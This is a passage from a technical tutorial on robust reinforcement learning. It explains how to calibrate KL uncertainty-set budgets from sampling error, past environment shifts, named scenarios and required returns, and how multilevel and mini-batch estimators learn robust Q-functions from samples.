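Lam measured the effect by requiring bounds to hold at 20 order quantities at once, so that the shop could pick any of them afterwards. With one degree of freedom, all the bounds held in only about 86% of runs when demand had five possible values, and in 82% to 85% when it was continuous. With k − 1 degrees of freedom, coverage for the five-value demand was about 99%. Lam's correction gives a budget between these two. It treats the estimation errors at different order quantities as correlated normal variables, finds the distribution of the largest squared error, and uses its 95% quantile. With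 this correction, coverage returned to roughly 95%.

How far the quantile has to rise depends on how many different value functions the data could lead to. If they could lead to any function of the next state, the largest squared error has the full k − 1 degrees of freedom, and the quantile is again 98.5. If all the plausible functions are similar, for example because value always falls with wear, their errors are strongly correlated and the quantile stays close to 3.84.

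Duchi and colleagues show that in one-off decision problems, one degree of freedom still gives the right coverage for the optimal value in large samples, even when the designer picks the best decision from the same data. This requires that a single decision is truly best, so that the choice settles down as data accumulate, and with it the function that the budget must cover. The smaller budget is risky when decisions are nearly tied or the sample is small. Neither result covers a robust MDP, where errors also pass from state to state through the value function, so 3.84/(2N) is a reasonable starting point but has no guarantee for the trained policy.

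The log can be split so that one half is used to compute the value function and the other to set the balls. This halves N and doubles δ to 0.07, still far below 0.90. However, the value function is independent of the second half only until the agent solves the robust equation again with those balls.

### Bayesian sets

*Beyond Confidence Regions* (Petrik and Russell, 2019) deals with the reused data by treating the transition probabilities, rather than the log, as random. The designer starts with a prior over these probabilities and updates it with the log. Given the log, the value function computed from it is fixed, and only the true transition probabilities remain uncertain. The agent can then check that one value function against the posterior without a penalty for having chosen it from the data.

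Their first method still covers the whole distribution. For each pair, it draws transition distributions from the posterior and finds the smallest ball around the posterior mean that contains the required share of them. They use L1 balls (the L1 distance is twice the total variation) but say the method extends easily to other shapes. For a KL ball, the designer would compute each draw's divergence from the posterior mean and take the required quantile. With 1,000 pairs and 95% joint confidence, that quantile is 99.995%, so the 1,000 draws per pair they use in their experiments would be far too few.

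The sets that these Bayesian ones replace can be so large that they are almost useless. Petrik and Russell's standard comparison is a set based on the Hoeffding inequality, which holds for any distribution. Its squared radius grows in proportion to the number of states. With 78 states, two actions and 55 observations per state-action pair, the adversary can move 75% of the probability. A tighter version reduces this to 34% if the designer knows the order of the states from best to worst.

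The second method, RSVF, covers only the value functions that matter. It starts with one candidate and finds, for each state-action pair, the level that the true expected next value exceeds with the required posterior probability. It then builds the smallest set whose worst case is no higher than that level, solves the robust MDP, and checks whether the resulting value function is also safe. If not, it adds that function to the list of candidates and repeats. The loop may never finish, but the agent can then use the first method for the pairs that still fail.

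In a test with a single update and a 95% target, values computed with the Hoeffding and first Bayesian sets never exceeded the true value in 200 simulated datasets. Those computed with RSVF did in 5% of the datasets, which is the rate the target allows. In two complete MDPs, no method overstated the return. RSVF still treats the estimates for all state-action pairs as wrong in the harmful direction at once, so even the tightest method was more cautious than the designer had specified. These tests used L1 sets, so the size of the gains may differ for KL balls.

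All of this depends on the prior. In RiverSwim, a standard test MDP, the first method improved only slightly on the Hoeffding sets with an uninformative prior, but did much better with an informative one. A prior concentrated on the wrong transition probabilities, however, would produce small sets that miss the true ones.

### The bus-engine study

We can also judge a budget by the decisions it leads to. *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity* (Blesch and Eisenhauer, 2021) does this with data that the economist John Rust published in 1987. Each month the maintenance manager Harold Zurcher decided, for every bus in a fleet, whether to do routine maintenance or replace the engine. Maintenance cost more the further a bus had travelled since its last engine replacement. Zurcher didn't know how far a bus would travel the next month, but he had records of past use.

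Blesch and Eisenhauer use 4,292 monthly observations of 37 similar buses and divide mileage into 78 bins of 5,000 miles. Each month a bus moves up zero, one or two bins. About 60% of the observations show a move of one bin, and only 1.2% show a move of two. Blesch and Eisenhauer set the size of the KL balls with the chi-square recipe, using k = 3 and N = 55, the average number of observations per bin.

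The adversary makes heavy use more likely. For a bus with 75,000 miles, the probability of the largest monthly move rises from 1.2% to 1.7% at a confidence level of 0.5 and to 2.5% at 0.95. With about half the data, it reaches 3.2% at 0.95. These changes are small compared with those in the table above because a two-bin month is only somewhat worse than a one-bin month. The adversary therefore uses most of its budget to turn zero-bin months into one-bin months.

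The policy changes much more than those probabilities suggest:

| Confidence level | δ | Probability of routine maintenance at 75,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 0.013 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 0.054 | 43% |

The policy is a probability because the manager also sees signs of wear that the model treats as random. In a simulation of one bus, the nominal rule replaced the first engine after 20 months, at 60,000 miles, and the rule for 0.95 replaced it four months later.

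So the more "robust" manager runs older engines, which is the opposite of what most people would call caution. A rough calculation, leaving out discounting and the random signs of wear, explains it. Suppose mileage rises by μ bins a month and the manager replaces engines at X bins. In the study a new engine costs 50 and a month's maintenance costs 0.4 per bin of mileage, so the average monthly cost is

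50μ/X + 0.4X/2, which is lowest at X = √(250μ).

At the observed rate of about 0.62 mileage bins a month, the best point to replace an engine is 12.5 bins, or about 62,000 miles. At the largest rate in the 95% ball, about 0.79, the best point rises to roughly 70,000 miles. When buses travel further each month, a new engine stays cheap to maintain for fewer months, so replacing the old one early is less worthwhile. The adversary makes the model's costs as high as it can, and the best response to high costs need not be the action an engineer would call safe. A designer should therefore check what the robust policy does before calling it cautious.

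### When each rule wins

Blesch and Eisenhauer first test the rules in environments on the edge of the ball. If the true transitions are the worst case at 0.95, the nominal rule performs about 14% worse than its model predicts. A robust rule can't recover all of that shortfall, because heavy use is expensive under any policy.

The nominal rule does better than the robust rules when the errors are small. The rule built for 0.5 beats it only if the true transitions are at least as bad as the worst case at 0.2, and the rule built for 0.95 beats it only if they are at least as bad as the worst case at 0.5.

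An error as harmful as the worst case at a confidence of 0.5 occurs in far fewer than half of datasets, because the error also has to point in the harmful direction. If average monthly mileage is what matters, that worst case corresponds to underestimating it by about 1.2 standard errors, and roughly 12% of datasets underestimate it by at least that much. The worst case at 0.2 corresponds to an underestimate of 0.67 standard errors, which about 25% of datasets reach or exceed. On this rough calculation, the 95% rule is worse than ignoring the uncertainty about seven times out of eight.

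It could still be the better choice if its rare wins were large enough. To find out, Blesch and Eisenhauer step back to the time before any data exist. They take a grid of possible true distributions, draw 100 samples of 55 observations from each, build rules at different confidence levels from every sample, and compute how each rule performs on average under the distribution that produced the data. Three criteria then combine the results:

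- Maximin finds the true distribution under which a rule does worst, and picks the rule whose worst result is best.
- Minimax regret compares each rule with what a manager who knew the truth could have achieved, and picks the rule whose largest shortfall is smallest.
- The subjective Bayes criterion picks the rule with the best average over all the distributions, here with equal weights.

| Criterion | Best confidence level | Equivalent δ at N = 55 |
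|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 0.36 | 0.008 |
| Minimax regret | 0.1 | 0.002 |
| Average under a uniform prior | 0 | 0 |

The recipe gives a budget of 0.054 at the conventional 95% level. Even a designer who uses maximin, which considers only the worst case, would choose about a seventh of that. A designer who cares about regret would use less than a twentieth, and one who cares about average performance would use no adversary.

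The most pessimistic criterion doesn't choose the most pessimistic rule, because the estimate at the centre of the ball moves with the truth. Blesch and Eisenhauer point out that if the truth is the extreme worst case, every logged transition will be to the worst state, so the nominal rule will plan for exactly that. The extra pessimism of a large ball adds nothing there, and it does harm when the truth is milder.

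### How far the bus result carries

The result concerns an altered version of Rust's problem, in which Blesch and Eisenhauer raised the maintenance and replacement costs until mileage had a considerable effect on decisions. They did this because, with Rust's own cost estimates, most decisions depend on signs of wear that the model treats as random. Uncertainty about mileage hardly matters in that case, so the choice of δ would have made little difference.

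The true distributions come from a coarse grid of 36, with probabilities in steps of 0.1 and at least a 10% chance of each outcome. The estimated distribution, which gives one outcome a 1.2% chance, is far from typical of them. The test therefore provides little evidence about rare events, which are the hardest to estimate and the usual reason for wanting robustness. The problem also has no catastrophic outcomes, so 0.36 may not be the best confidence level under maximin for an agent that can wreck a machine. The test varied the confidence level in steps of 0.1, so the 0.36 is presumably interpolated.

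In their analysis of Rust's data, Blesch and Eisenhauer use a single mileage distribution for all 78 bins. They estimate it from all 4,292 observations but size each ball as if they had only 55. If the bins do share a distribution, using the full N in the recipe gives δ ≈ 0.0007, and the policies in the table are far more cautious than the data warrant. If the bins differ, 55 is too high for old engines. Only about 220 observations are above 300,000 miles, or 12 per bin, which would give δ ≈ 0.25. The simulated comparison avoids this inconsistency because each sample has 55 observations in total. But it tests an error that is the same in every state and so builds up over time. If each state had a separate error, some would cancel, and the case for a large budget would probably be weaker still.

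The numbers 0.36 and 0.1 are therefore not defaults for other problems, but the procedure is easy to copy for a small MDP. The designer lists plausible environments, including any with rare disasters, simulates logs the same size as the real one from each, trains at several budgets, and scores each policy in the environment that produced its log. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) automates a similar idea for one-step decisions, using sets other than KL balls. It first fits the radius to a high quantile of past forecast errors, then adjusts it to improve the resulting decisions, with separate penalties to keep it from growing too large or collapsing. For a KL ball, the chi-square value can serve as the first estimate, and the simulated decisions will often justify lowering it.

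## Setting the budget to cover a changed environment

More data from the old environment can't reduce the budget needed to cover a change in environment. After 10,000 trials of the action that fails 10% of the time, a budget of about 0.0002 nats covers sampling error, but if the failure rate at deployment is 20%, covering the change takes 0.044 nats. Liu and colleagues take δ as given, but they add that one could estimate the shift from past datasets collected in different environments.

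Choosing this budget therefore requires a judgement about the future. In *Distributional Robust Batch Contextual Bandits*, Blanchet, Si and colleagues (2020) train policies for one-step decisions against a KL adversary and call the choice of δ "more a managerial decision rather than a scientific procedure". Evidence can still narrow the range of reasonable values for δ.

### Measuring how much past environments differed

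A designer with logs from several sites, periods or simulators can measure how much they differ. If an action failed 10% of the time at one site and 20% at the next, the KL divergence is 0.044 nats. The new site comes first in the formula because the ball limits KL(P‖P0), where P is the environment the policy will meet. The reverse order gives 0.037. If the agent will train on all the known sites and then move to an unknown one, the designer should mimic that move by leaving out one site at a time and computing its divergence from the others pooled together.

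Small logs make these estimates too high. Two sites that behave identically will still show slightly different frequencies, and since a divergence can't be negative, noise pushes the average up. For k outcomes and logs of n₁ and n₂ observations, the average estimate for identical sites is about

(k − 1)/2 × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂).

With ten outcomes and 100 observations at each site, this is 0.09 nats, twice the real shift in the example. To correct this bias, the designer can pool the two logs, split them at random into parts of the original sizes, compute the divergence between the parts, and repeat many times. Subtracting the average of these divergences from the measured one removes most of the bias. The designer needs to merge rare outcomes first, because one outcome that appears only at the new site makes the estimate infinite.

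Blanchet and colleagues measured such shifts in data on 180,002 Michigan voters in 101 cities. Before the August 2006 primary, experimenters had sent some households one of four letters meant to increase turnout. The policy decides which letter, if any, each voter should get. Blanchet and colleagues split the cities at random 100 times, each time estimating the divergence of the voters in 20% of the cities from those in the rest. About 90% of the estimates were below 0.2.

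That figure is the sum of two differences, one in who lives in the cities and one in how similar voters respond to the same letter, so a designer shouldn't copy it into a Q-table. In a Q-table the voter's characteristics would be the state, so the ball around a letter's reward needs to cover only the difference in responses. That difference is itself an average over voters, and the responses of some kinds of voter may have shifted much more than others. Pooling about 20 cities also evens out their differences, so a single new city could easily differ more from the rest than these estimates suggest.

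With few past environments, even the largest observed shift is a weak guide to the budget. If the next shift comes from the same source as m earlier ones, it will exceed all of them with probability 1/(m + 1). This probability is one in six after five shifts and falls to 5% after 19.

### Converting named scenarios into nats

People who know the task can often name changes that have never happened, such as a cheaper supplier or a wetter climate. The designer can measure each change in nats by computing the KL divergence with the changed environment as P and the nominal model as P0.

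| Scenario | Divergence in nats |
|---|---|
| A 1% failure rate rises to 2% | 0.004 |
| A 10% failure rate rises to 20% | 0.044 |
| Normally distributed demand falls by half a standard deviation | 0.125 |
| A 1% failure rate rises to 10% | 0.144 |
| A 10% failure rate rises to 30% | 0.154 |
| An outcome missing from the nominal model occurs 1% of the time | infinite |

The same conversion can check a budget someone else chose. Liu and colleagues trained their inventory policy at δ = 1. In their most extreme test, two of the eleven demand levels accounted for 64% of the probability instead of 18%. That shift is 0.50 nats, so the training budget was twice what that test required.

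A ball large enough to contain a scenario also contains many other changes, and some may be far worse. Suppose the designer of the machine with a 1% chance of a wreck worth −1,000 worries that ordinary failures will double from 10%. Covering that scenario takes a budget of about 0.044 nats, and the scenario itself would lower the action's value from −1.1 to −2.1. But the adversary will again use the budget to make wrecks more likely, which lowers the value to about −43.

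If the designer can describe a change precisely, training for that change may work better than a ball that contains it. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, simulates a household that decides how much to save while its income varies. The test raises the chance of the lowest of five incomes from 5% to 30%, and the whole shift comes to about 0.63 nats. Returns are negative, so values closer to zero are better:

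| Policy | Income as expected | Income after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −4.94 | −8.69 |
| Robust, at a price of 2 per nat | −4.95 | −8.49 |
| Trained on the shifted incomes | −5.47 | −7.61 |

The robust policy lost almost nothing when incomes stayed the same, but when they shifted, it recovered less than a fifth as much as the policy trained on the shifted incomes. A lower penalty per nat would have given more protection but lost more when incomes stayed the same. If the designer has several precise scenarios, the adversary can choose among them separately at each state-action pair. The uncertainty set is still rectangular, and the worst case is the lowest of a few averages. A KL ball is more useful for changes that nobody can describe in advance.

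### How long a change could go unnoticed

Economists limit the adversary differently. Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, argue that a decision-maker should guard against models that are hard to distinguish from the nominal one with limited data. They imagine a tester who considers the nominal model and one alternative equally likely at first, then picks whichever makes the observed data more probable. The detection-error probability is the average of the tester's chances of choosing wrongly under each model. It is 50% when the models are identical, and it falls as data accumulate when they differ.

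Suppose the adversary uses 0.1 nats at every step. After 100 steps, the log-likelihood ratio in favour of the adversary's model will average 10 if that model is true, and a ratio of 10 means the record is about 22,000 times more probable under that model than under the nominal one. For the machine that nominally fails 1% of the time, 0.1 nats raises the failure chance to 8%, so 100 steps of operation across a fleet would produce about 8 failures instead of 1. An engineer who concludes that the rate has risen whenever there are four or more failures would have a detection-error probability of about 3%.

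For a shift in the mean of normally distributed outcomes, Anderson and colleagues' bound on the detection error after N steps is ½ exp(−Nδ/4), or about 4% here. Okubo's *On the Computation of Detection Error Probabilities under Normality Assumptions* gives a method for computing the exact value in models with independent normal errors, which is 1.3% in this simple case. A designer can also choose a detection error first and calculate the budget from it. If a shift counts as hard to detect when its detection error is at least 10%, the largest budget is about 3.3/N, which is 0.033 for 100 steps and 0.0033 for 1,000. Rawat credits Barillas and co-workers with proposing this kind of calibration for KL balls in 2009.

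This budget falls as 1/N, so it depends on what N counts. Anderson and colleagues use the record the decision-maker already has, and their alternative is a model that could have been true all along, so their method gives another budget for sampling error. For a future change, N should be the number of steps the deployed agent will run before someone compares its record with the nominal model and can intervene. That comparison would probably reveal a lasting change much larger than 3.3/N nats per step.

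The calculation therefore limits how long a wrong model can go unnoticed, but not how much damage a sudden change can do in that time. If a failure rate jumps from 10% to 100%, two or three failures in a row make the change obvious, but the first may already have destroyed the machine. The method suits gradual losses that an operator can stop, such as wasted stock. Evidence also accumulates only where the change occurs, so 100 trials of an action that comes up once in 1,000 steps take 100,000 steps. And a real operator doesn't know which alternative to test for, so detection will usually take longer than in a test between two known models. Anderson and colleagues describe their pairwise test as too simple in some ways.

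### Working back from a required return

A manager may know what the agent has to earn without knowing how the environment will change. For this case, Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, describe a "satisficing" approach, which Brown, De Giorgi and Sim proposed in 2012. It finds the largest δ at which some policy still earns the required return in the worst case. The best worst-case return never rises as δ grows, so a program can solve the robust problem at one δ, raise δ if the result is above the required return or lower it if the result is below, and repeat.

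For the machine that earns 1 per step until it fails, the nominal value at γ = 0.99 is about 50. If the owner needs a value of at least 40, the largest allowable budget is 0.0012 nats per step, which lets the failure chance rise from 1% to only 1.5%. The calculation uses the whole return, so it accounts for the adversary getting a new budget at every step.

The budget δ can be very sensitive to the target. In the earlier choice between a certain reward of 7.5 and a gamble that gives 10 with probability 0.9, a target of 8 gives δ = 0.044, and a target of 7.6 gives δ = 0.082. A target of 7.5 puts no limit on δ, because the safe action meets it in every environment. Lowering the target from 7.6 to 7.5 therefore switches the agent from the gamble to the safe action, which reduces its average reward by 1.5 if the environment doesn't change.

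Blanchet and colleagues suggest a version of this method that treats robustness as insurance. The designer decides how much value to give up as a premium, then picks the largest δ that lowers the best worst-case value by no more than that amount. If the environment stays the same, the actual loss can't exceed that amount and is usually smaller, because the policy does at least as well in the original environment as in its worst case.

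A required return is the least the designer can accept, which may have little to do with how the environment will change. A business with wide margins gets a large δ even if its environment is stable. This δ is more useful as a check against the named scenarios. If the target allows only 0.02 nats and a plausible scenario needs 0.044, no policy can guarantee the target over a ball that contains the scenario, and the designer should reconsider the target or the system. Blesch and Eisenhauer also object that fixing the worst-case performance ignores what the policy loses in other cases.

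### Calibrating on held-out environments

The designer can also train at several budgets and test the policies outside the training data. Gotoh and colleagues argue that keeping the δ with the highest average return, as many people would, misses the main benefit of robustness, which is lower variance. They plot the mean return against the variance for each δ. Their δ is the inverse of the penalty per nat, so its values aren't in nats.

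In one example they chose a portfolio of ten assets from only 50 months of returns. A δ of 3 in their units reduced the estimated variance by 42% and the expected utility by only 0.07%. Choosing δ by the average alone would have led to no robustness, while the usual confidence levels of 90% to 99% gave very conservative portfolios. They prove that a small step away from the ordinary optimum generally reduces the variance much more than the mean when the reward is a smooth, concave function of the decision. The mean is flat at that optimum, so it falls in proportion to the square of the step, while the variance usually isn't flat there and falls in proportion to the step itself.

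An agent that chooses among a few separate actions can't adjust its choice gradually. In the gamble above, the choice stays the same until δ reaches 0.092, when the mean drops from 9 to 7.5 and the variance from 9 to 0. In a large Q-table, however, the first actions to change as δ grows will often be those whose values were nearly tied with an alternative, so the first reductions in variance may still lower the mean only slightly.

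Gotoh and colleagues estimate the curve with the bootstrap. They resample the data, optimise on each sample at every δ, and score the results on the original data. All the samples come from one environment, so this addresses only sampling error. To prepare for a change, the designer should use whole environments instead of samples, training on all but one and testing on that one. Blanchet and colleagues did this with 101 cities, leaving out each in turn. The reward was 1 if the person voted and 0 otherwise, minus the cost of the action.

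| Training budget δ | Standard deviation across cities | Return at the 5th percentile | Return at the 20th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.099 | −0.110 | −0.036 |
| 0.1 | 0.099 | −0.101 | −0.022 |
| 0.2 | 0.090 | −0.079 | −0.022 |
| 0.3 | 0.086 | −0.068 | −0.019 |
| 0.4 | 0.086 | −0.068 | −0.020 |

Returns in the worst cities improved up to about δ = 0.3 and then stopped improving, while average returns stayed close to those of the ordinary policy. At δ = 0.4 the policy sent almost no one a letter, because doing nothing had the least variable reward.

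Two features of the test probably make robustness look better than it is. Blanchet and colleagues set the cost of each action close to the turnout it produced, so every action was worth about zero on average and a cautious choice lost very little. They also could score each policy only on the voters who happened to have received the action it would choose. The experiment gave no letter to 10 in 18 voters and each kind of letter to 2 in 18, so the per-voter variance of the score is more than five times as high for a policy that sends letters as for one that sends none. In small cities, some of the drop in spread would appear even if all the cities were identical.

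### When past shifts understate future ones

The five methods respond differently if the next change is larger than any so far.

| Method | Main assumption | If the next shift is larger than past ones |
|---|---|---|
| Past differences | The next shift resembles earlier ones | δ is too small, with no warning |
| Named scenarios | Someone has thought of the changes that matter | δ is large enough only if the list includes such a shift |
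| Detection error | Someone monitors the agent and can intervene in time | δ stays the same, and early losses are unprotected |
| Required return | The target reflects what the designer needs | δ stays the same, and the return may miss the target |
| Held-out environments | The next environment resembles those held out | δ is probably too small, because milder tests reward less caution |

Only the scenarios can include a shift larger than any in the data, so a designer who relies on past differences or held-out environments should add some scenarios. Multiplying δ by a safety factor adds less protection than it appears to. For example, doubling a budget of 0.044 nats raises the failure rate it covers from 20% to only about 25%. It is clearer to add the margin to the failure rate and then convert that rate to a budget. A rate of 30% gives a budget of 0.154 nats.

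The possibility of a larger shift doesn't always justify a larger budget. An agent with δ = 0.05 takes the gamble, and an agent with δ = 0.154 takes the sure 7.5. If the failure rate rises to 30%, the gamble is worth 7, so the cautious agent earns 0.5 more. If the rate stays at 10%, the cautious agent earns 1.5 less. The larger budget does better on average only if the designer thinks the larger shift is more than 75% likely. That threshold would be lower if failure did much more harm than the loss of a reward of 10, so the designer should compare the losses before enlarging the budget.

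### Combining it with the budget for sampling error

The ball is centred on the estimated model, so it has to cover both the error in that estimate and any later change. The sum of the budgets for each can be too small because KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality: the divergence from A to C can exceed the divergence from A to B plus the divergence from B to C. Suppose an action's true failure rate was 10%, the estimate from the log is 7%, and the rate at deployment is 20%. The shift is 0.044 nats and the estimation error is 0.006, which add up to about 0.05, but the divergence of the deployment distribution from the estimate is 0.090.

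The reason is that the divergence averages over the new environment:

KL(new‖estimate) = KL(new‖old) + average under the new distribution of log(old/estimate)

The log understates failures, and failures become twice as common after the change, so the mistake counts for more. For small changes the square root of the divergence behaves much like a distance. When both errors may point in the harmful direction, a better rule is therefore to add the square roots and square the result:

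combined δ ≈ (√δ_shift + √δ_sampling)²

The table shows a test of this rule for a failure rate that rises from 10% to 20%. The sampling budget is the one-sided 95% value, 2.71/(2N). The last column is the budget needed when the old failure rate estimated from the log is too low by an amount that about one log in twenty would reach.

| Trials N | Sampling budget | Simple sum | Square-root rule | Budget needed |
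|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.014 | 0.058 | 0.107 | 0.140 |
| 1,000 | 0.0014 | 0.046 | 0.061 | 0.065 |
| 10,000 | 0.00014 | 0.045 | 0.049 | 0.050 |

More data bring the total down towards 0.044 but never below it. The square-root rule works well for large logs but still gives too low a budget for 100 trials. With a small log, the designer can simulate the combined error by treating the estimated model as the truth, applying the shift to it, drawing many new logs of size N, and computing the divergence of the shifted model from each new estimate. The 95th percentile of these divergences is the combined budget. As with any bootstrap, this can't account for outcomes missing from the original log.

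Some ways of setting the shift budget already include sampling error, and a further allowance would then count it twice:

- A raw divergence between two logs contains the noise in both. The designer should either remove the noise and then combine the result with a sampling budget, or use the raw figure alone.
- A scenario that names a final rate, such as 20% failures, needs no allowance for error in the old rate. The designer can compute its divergence from the estimated model directly, which gives 0.090 if the log shows 7%. A scenario in which the rate doubles does need one, because an error in the old rate carries over to the new one.
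- Held-out calibration uses policies trained on finite logs, so the chosen δ already reflects both kinds of error, as long as the final log is about as large as those in the test.
- A required return sets one total budget around the estimate, and sampling error uses up part of it.
- A detection-error budget based on the existing log covers much the same risk as a chi-square budget, so the designer should use only one of them.

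The combined budget, like its two parts, should differ between state-action pairs. An action that appears 10,000 times in the log might need a budget of 0.05 nats if a new supplier could affect its outcomes. Another action with the same amount of data needs almost none if its outcomes depend only on fixed rules.

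## Training the Q-function at a given budget, and what it costs in samples

Once the designer has fixed δ, the agent still has to learn the robust Q-function from samples. Putting the samples straight into the worst-case formula produces a policy that is less robust than δ implies, and with one sample per update it provides no robustness at all.

### Why the ordinary update fails

The next-state part of the robust target is the highest value, over β ≥ 0, of

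−β log(average of exp(−V(s′)/β)) − βδ.

The average is under the nominal model, which the agent doesn't know. If the agent uses only the next state it has just seen, the logarithm undoes the exponential and leaves V(s′) − βδ, which is highest at β = 0, where it equals V(s′). The reward term reduces to r in the same way. As Liu and colleagues point out, the target is then r + γ max_b Q(s′, b), the same as in ordinary Q-learning. A designer could set δ = 5, run this update and get a non-robust policy without any error message.

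A larger batch only partly solves the problem. For a gamble worth 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, the exact robust value at δ = 0.1 is 7.43. The table shows the average estimate over many batches, and the budget at which the exact robust value would equal that average.

| Samples per batch | Average estimate | Equivalent budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 8.60 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 7.86 | 0.056 |
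| 100 | 7.45 | 0.098 |

The estimate is too high on average because the logarithm is taken after each batch is averaged. Since −log is convex, its mean over many batches exceeds its value at the true average. Choosing the best β separately for each batch raises the estimate further. With batches of ten, the agent therefore values this gamble as if the budget were about half of what the designer chose.

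Small step sizes average out random noise, but they don't remove a bias that is in the same direction at every update. The bias also builds up through the Bellman equation. If every target is too high by 0.02, the final Q-values can be up to 0.02/(1−γ) too high, which is 2 at γ = 0.99.

### The multilevel estimator

Liu and colleagues remove the bias with a technique called multilevel Monte Carlo, which adds a random correction to the one-sample estimate. For each state-action pair, the agent does the following:

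1. Draw a random level N, which equals n with probability p_n = g(1−g)^n, where the designer picks g.
2. Draw 2^(N+1) samples from the simulator.
3. Compute the worst case from all the samples, then from the odd-numbered half and the even-numbered half separately.
4. Subtract the average of the two halves from the result for the full batch. Call the difference Δ.
5. Use the value of the first sample plus Δ/p_N as the estimate.

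To see why this works, let W(m) be the average worst-case estimate from a batch of m samples. At level n, the average of Δ is W(2^(n+1)) − W(2^n). Dividing by p_n cancels the probability of drawing that level, so the average correction is the sum of these differences over all levels:

[W(2) − W(1)] + [W(4) − W(2)] + [W(8) − W(4)] + …

Everything cancels except −W(1) and the limit for an infinitely large batch. The first sample contributes W(1) on average, leaving the limit, which is the true worst case. In the gamble, the first sample averages 9 and the corrections average −1.57, so the total averages 7.43.

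A single estimate can be far from that average. Suppose g = 0.625, N = 0, and the two samples are one success and one failure. The full batch gives 2.80 and the halves give 10 and 0, so Δ is −2.20 and the correction is −3.52. If the failure came first, the estimate is −3.52, even though no outcome is worth less than 0. At N = 3, the agent multiplies Δ by about 30.

The choice of g determines how many samples this takes. Each level needs twice as many samples as the one before but is only 1−g times as likely, so its contribution to the average number of samples changes by a factor of 2(1−g). If g is below ½, the contributions grow and the expected number of samples for a single update is infinite. Liu and colleagues' convergence proof covers only values of g below ½.

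Any finite run still uses a finite number of samples. In their inventory test at δ = 1, runs with g = 0.49 took about 1,870 updates of the table and 2.96 million samples. Runs with g = 0.6, which their proof doesn't cover, reached the same policy in about as many updates, but with only 0.82 million samples. With 66 state-action pairs, that is an average of about 24 samples per pair and update at g = 0.49, and 7 at g = 0.6. When g is below ½, this average tends to rise as the run gets longer, because longer runs are more likely to include a rare, enormous batch.

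Training stopped when no entry changed by more than 0.05 in one update. This is a weak test because the step size had by then fallen to about 0.005, so an entry could differ from its target by 9 and still change by less than 0.05. A designer should compare the table with a fresh, large-sample estimate of the targets before treating it as finished.

### A repair, and the condition attached to it

In 2023, Wang and colleagues fixed the method by choosing g between ½ and ¾. The lower limit keeps the expected number of samples finite, and the upper limit controls the variance. When the worst case is a smooth function of the nominal probabilities, Δ shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the batch size, so Δ² falls to about a quarter with each level. Each level contributes Δ² divided by the level's probability to the variance, so the contribution changes by a factor of about 1/(4(1−g)) from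 one level to the next. This factor is below 1 only if g is below ¾.

They use g = 0.625, close to the value that minimises their bound on the total number of samples. With this value, each state-action pair needs an average of 10 samples per update, 5 for the reward and 5 for the next state. In an inventory test with 300 runs of each method, their version reached every error level with fewer samples than Liu and colleagues' version. The average error fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples.

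The proof, however, assumes a small budget:

1 − e^(−δ) ≤ p_min/2,

where p_min, the smallest positive probability, here covers rewards as well as transitions. This condition prevents any update from collapsing onto its worst outcome, because outcomes that leave out at least one other have a total probability of at most 1 − p_min, which is less than the e^(−δ) that a collapse requires. Near a collapse, the worst case can stop being smooth, and the argument for the noise limit fails.

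If the least likely outcome of any state-action pair has a probability of 10%, the condition allows δ up to 0.051, which is enough to cover a failure rate doubling from 10% to 20%. If some outcome has a probability of 1%, the limit falls to 0.005 for every state-action pair, including those where nothing rare can happen.

Wang and colleagues' inventory test violates the condition. Demand takes eight values with equal probability, so p_min is at most 1/8 and the condition allows a budget of at most about 0.064. The test uses 0.5, nearly eight times as much, and the algorithm still converges. They call the condition technical and conjecture that the same bounds hold without it. The test supports the conjecture for one small problem with no rare outcomes, but it provides little evidence about problems with rare outcomes.

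### Accepting a small bias

An agent can also keep the simple batch estimate and make the batch large enough. Wang and colleagues analysed this approach in 2024. At every update, their mini-batch algorithm draws n samples for each pair, computes the worst case from them, takes a step and discards the samples. After k updates, the error is at most a constant and some logarithms times

1/((1−γ)³k) + 1/(p_min³(1−γ)²n) + 1/(p_min(1−γ)^2.5 √(nk)).

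The term with only k comes from the arbitrary starting table and disappears with more updates. The term with only n is the bias, which more updates cannot reduce. The last term is the noise, which falls with the total number of samples. Halving the error therefore takes twice the batch size and twice as many updates, or four times as many samples.

The method works because the bias shrinks as 1/n while the noise in one batch shrinks only as 1/√n. With batches of 100 in the gamble, the bias is about 0.02 and the standard deviation of one estimate is about 0.46.

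The same paper adds a variance-reduced version, which divides training into epochs. At the start of each epoch, the agent saves its current table and estimates that table's robust targets from a very large sample. It then updates as before, but uses the same small batch to estimate the targets for both the current and saved tables, and adds the difference to the large-sample estimate. When the two tables are close, most of the noise cancels. Each epoch halves the error bound and uses four times as many samples as the last for its large-sample estimate. Variance reduction removes a factor of 1/(1−γ) from the sample bound.

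In tests at γ = 0.6 and 0.7, the variance-reduced version had the smallest errors. The plain mini-batch version did slightly worse on average than the multilevel method, but its results varied much less. The mini-batch version is also much easier to program, so it is a reasonable first choice for an agent that must learn from a simulator.

The theory for both versions requires an even smaller budget, δ < p_min/24. For an action that fails 10% of the time, this limit is about 0.004, which lets the adversary raise the failure rate only to about 13%. The paper also tests δ = 0.1 on a problem whose least likely transition has a probability of at most 2.5%. That budget is about a hundred times the limit or more, yet the error still fell at the expected rate.

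Wang, Zou and Wang (2024), in *Model-Free Robust Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis*, removed the budget condition by capping the multilevel estimator at a maximum level, with g = ½. If N exceeds the maximum, the agent draws one sample and makes no correction. At g = ½, each permitted level raises the average number of samples by exactly one. For a run of 1,000 updates, their rule gives a cap of about 20, so an update needs on average about 22 reward samples and 22 next-state samples per pair.

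The cap brings back a very small bias. The sum of corrections now stops at the cap, so the estimator has the same average as an estimate computed from a batch of about 2 million samples. A single update may occasionally require a batch of that size, so a designer with a slow simulator should plan for that before starting the run.

### Learning from a single run

All of these algorithms need a simulator that can return to any state and draw many next states from it. A real machine produces only one next state per visit and continues from there.

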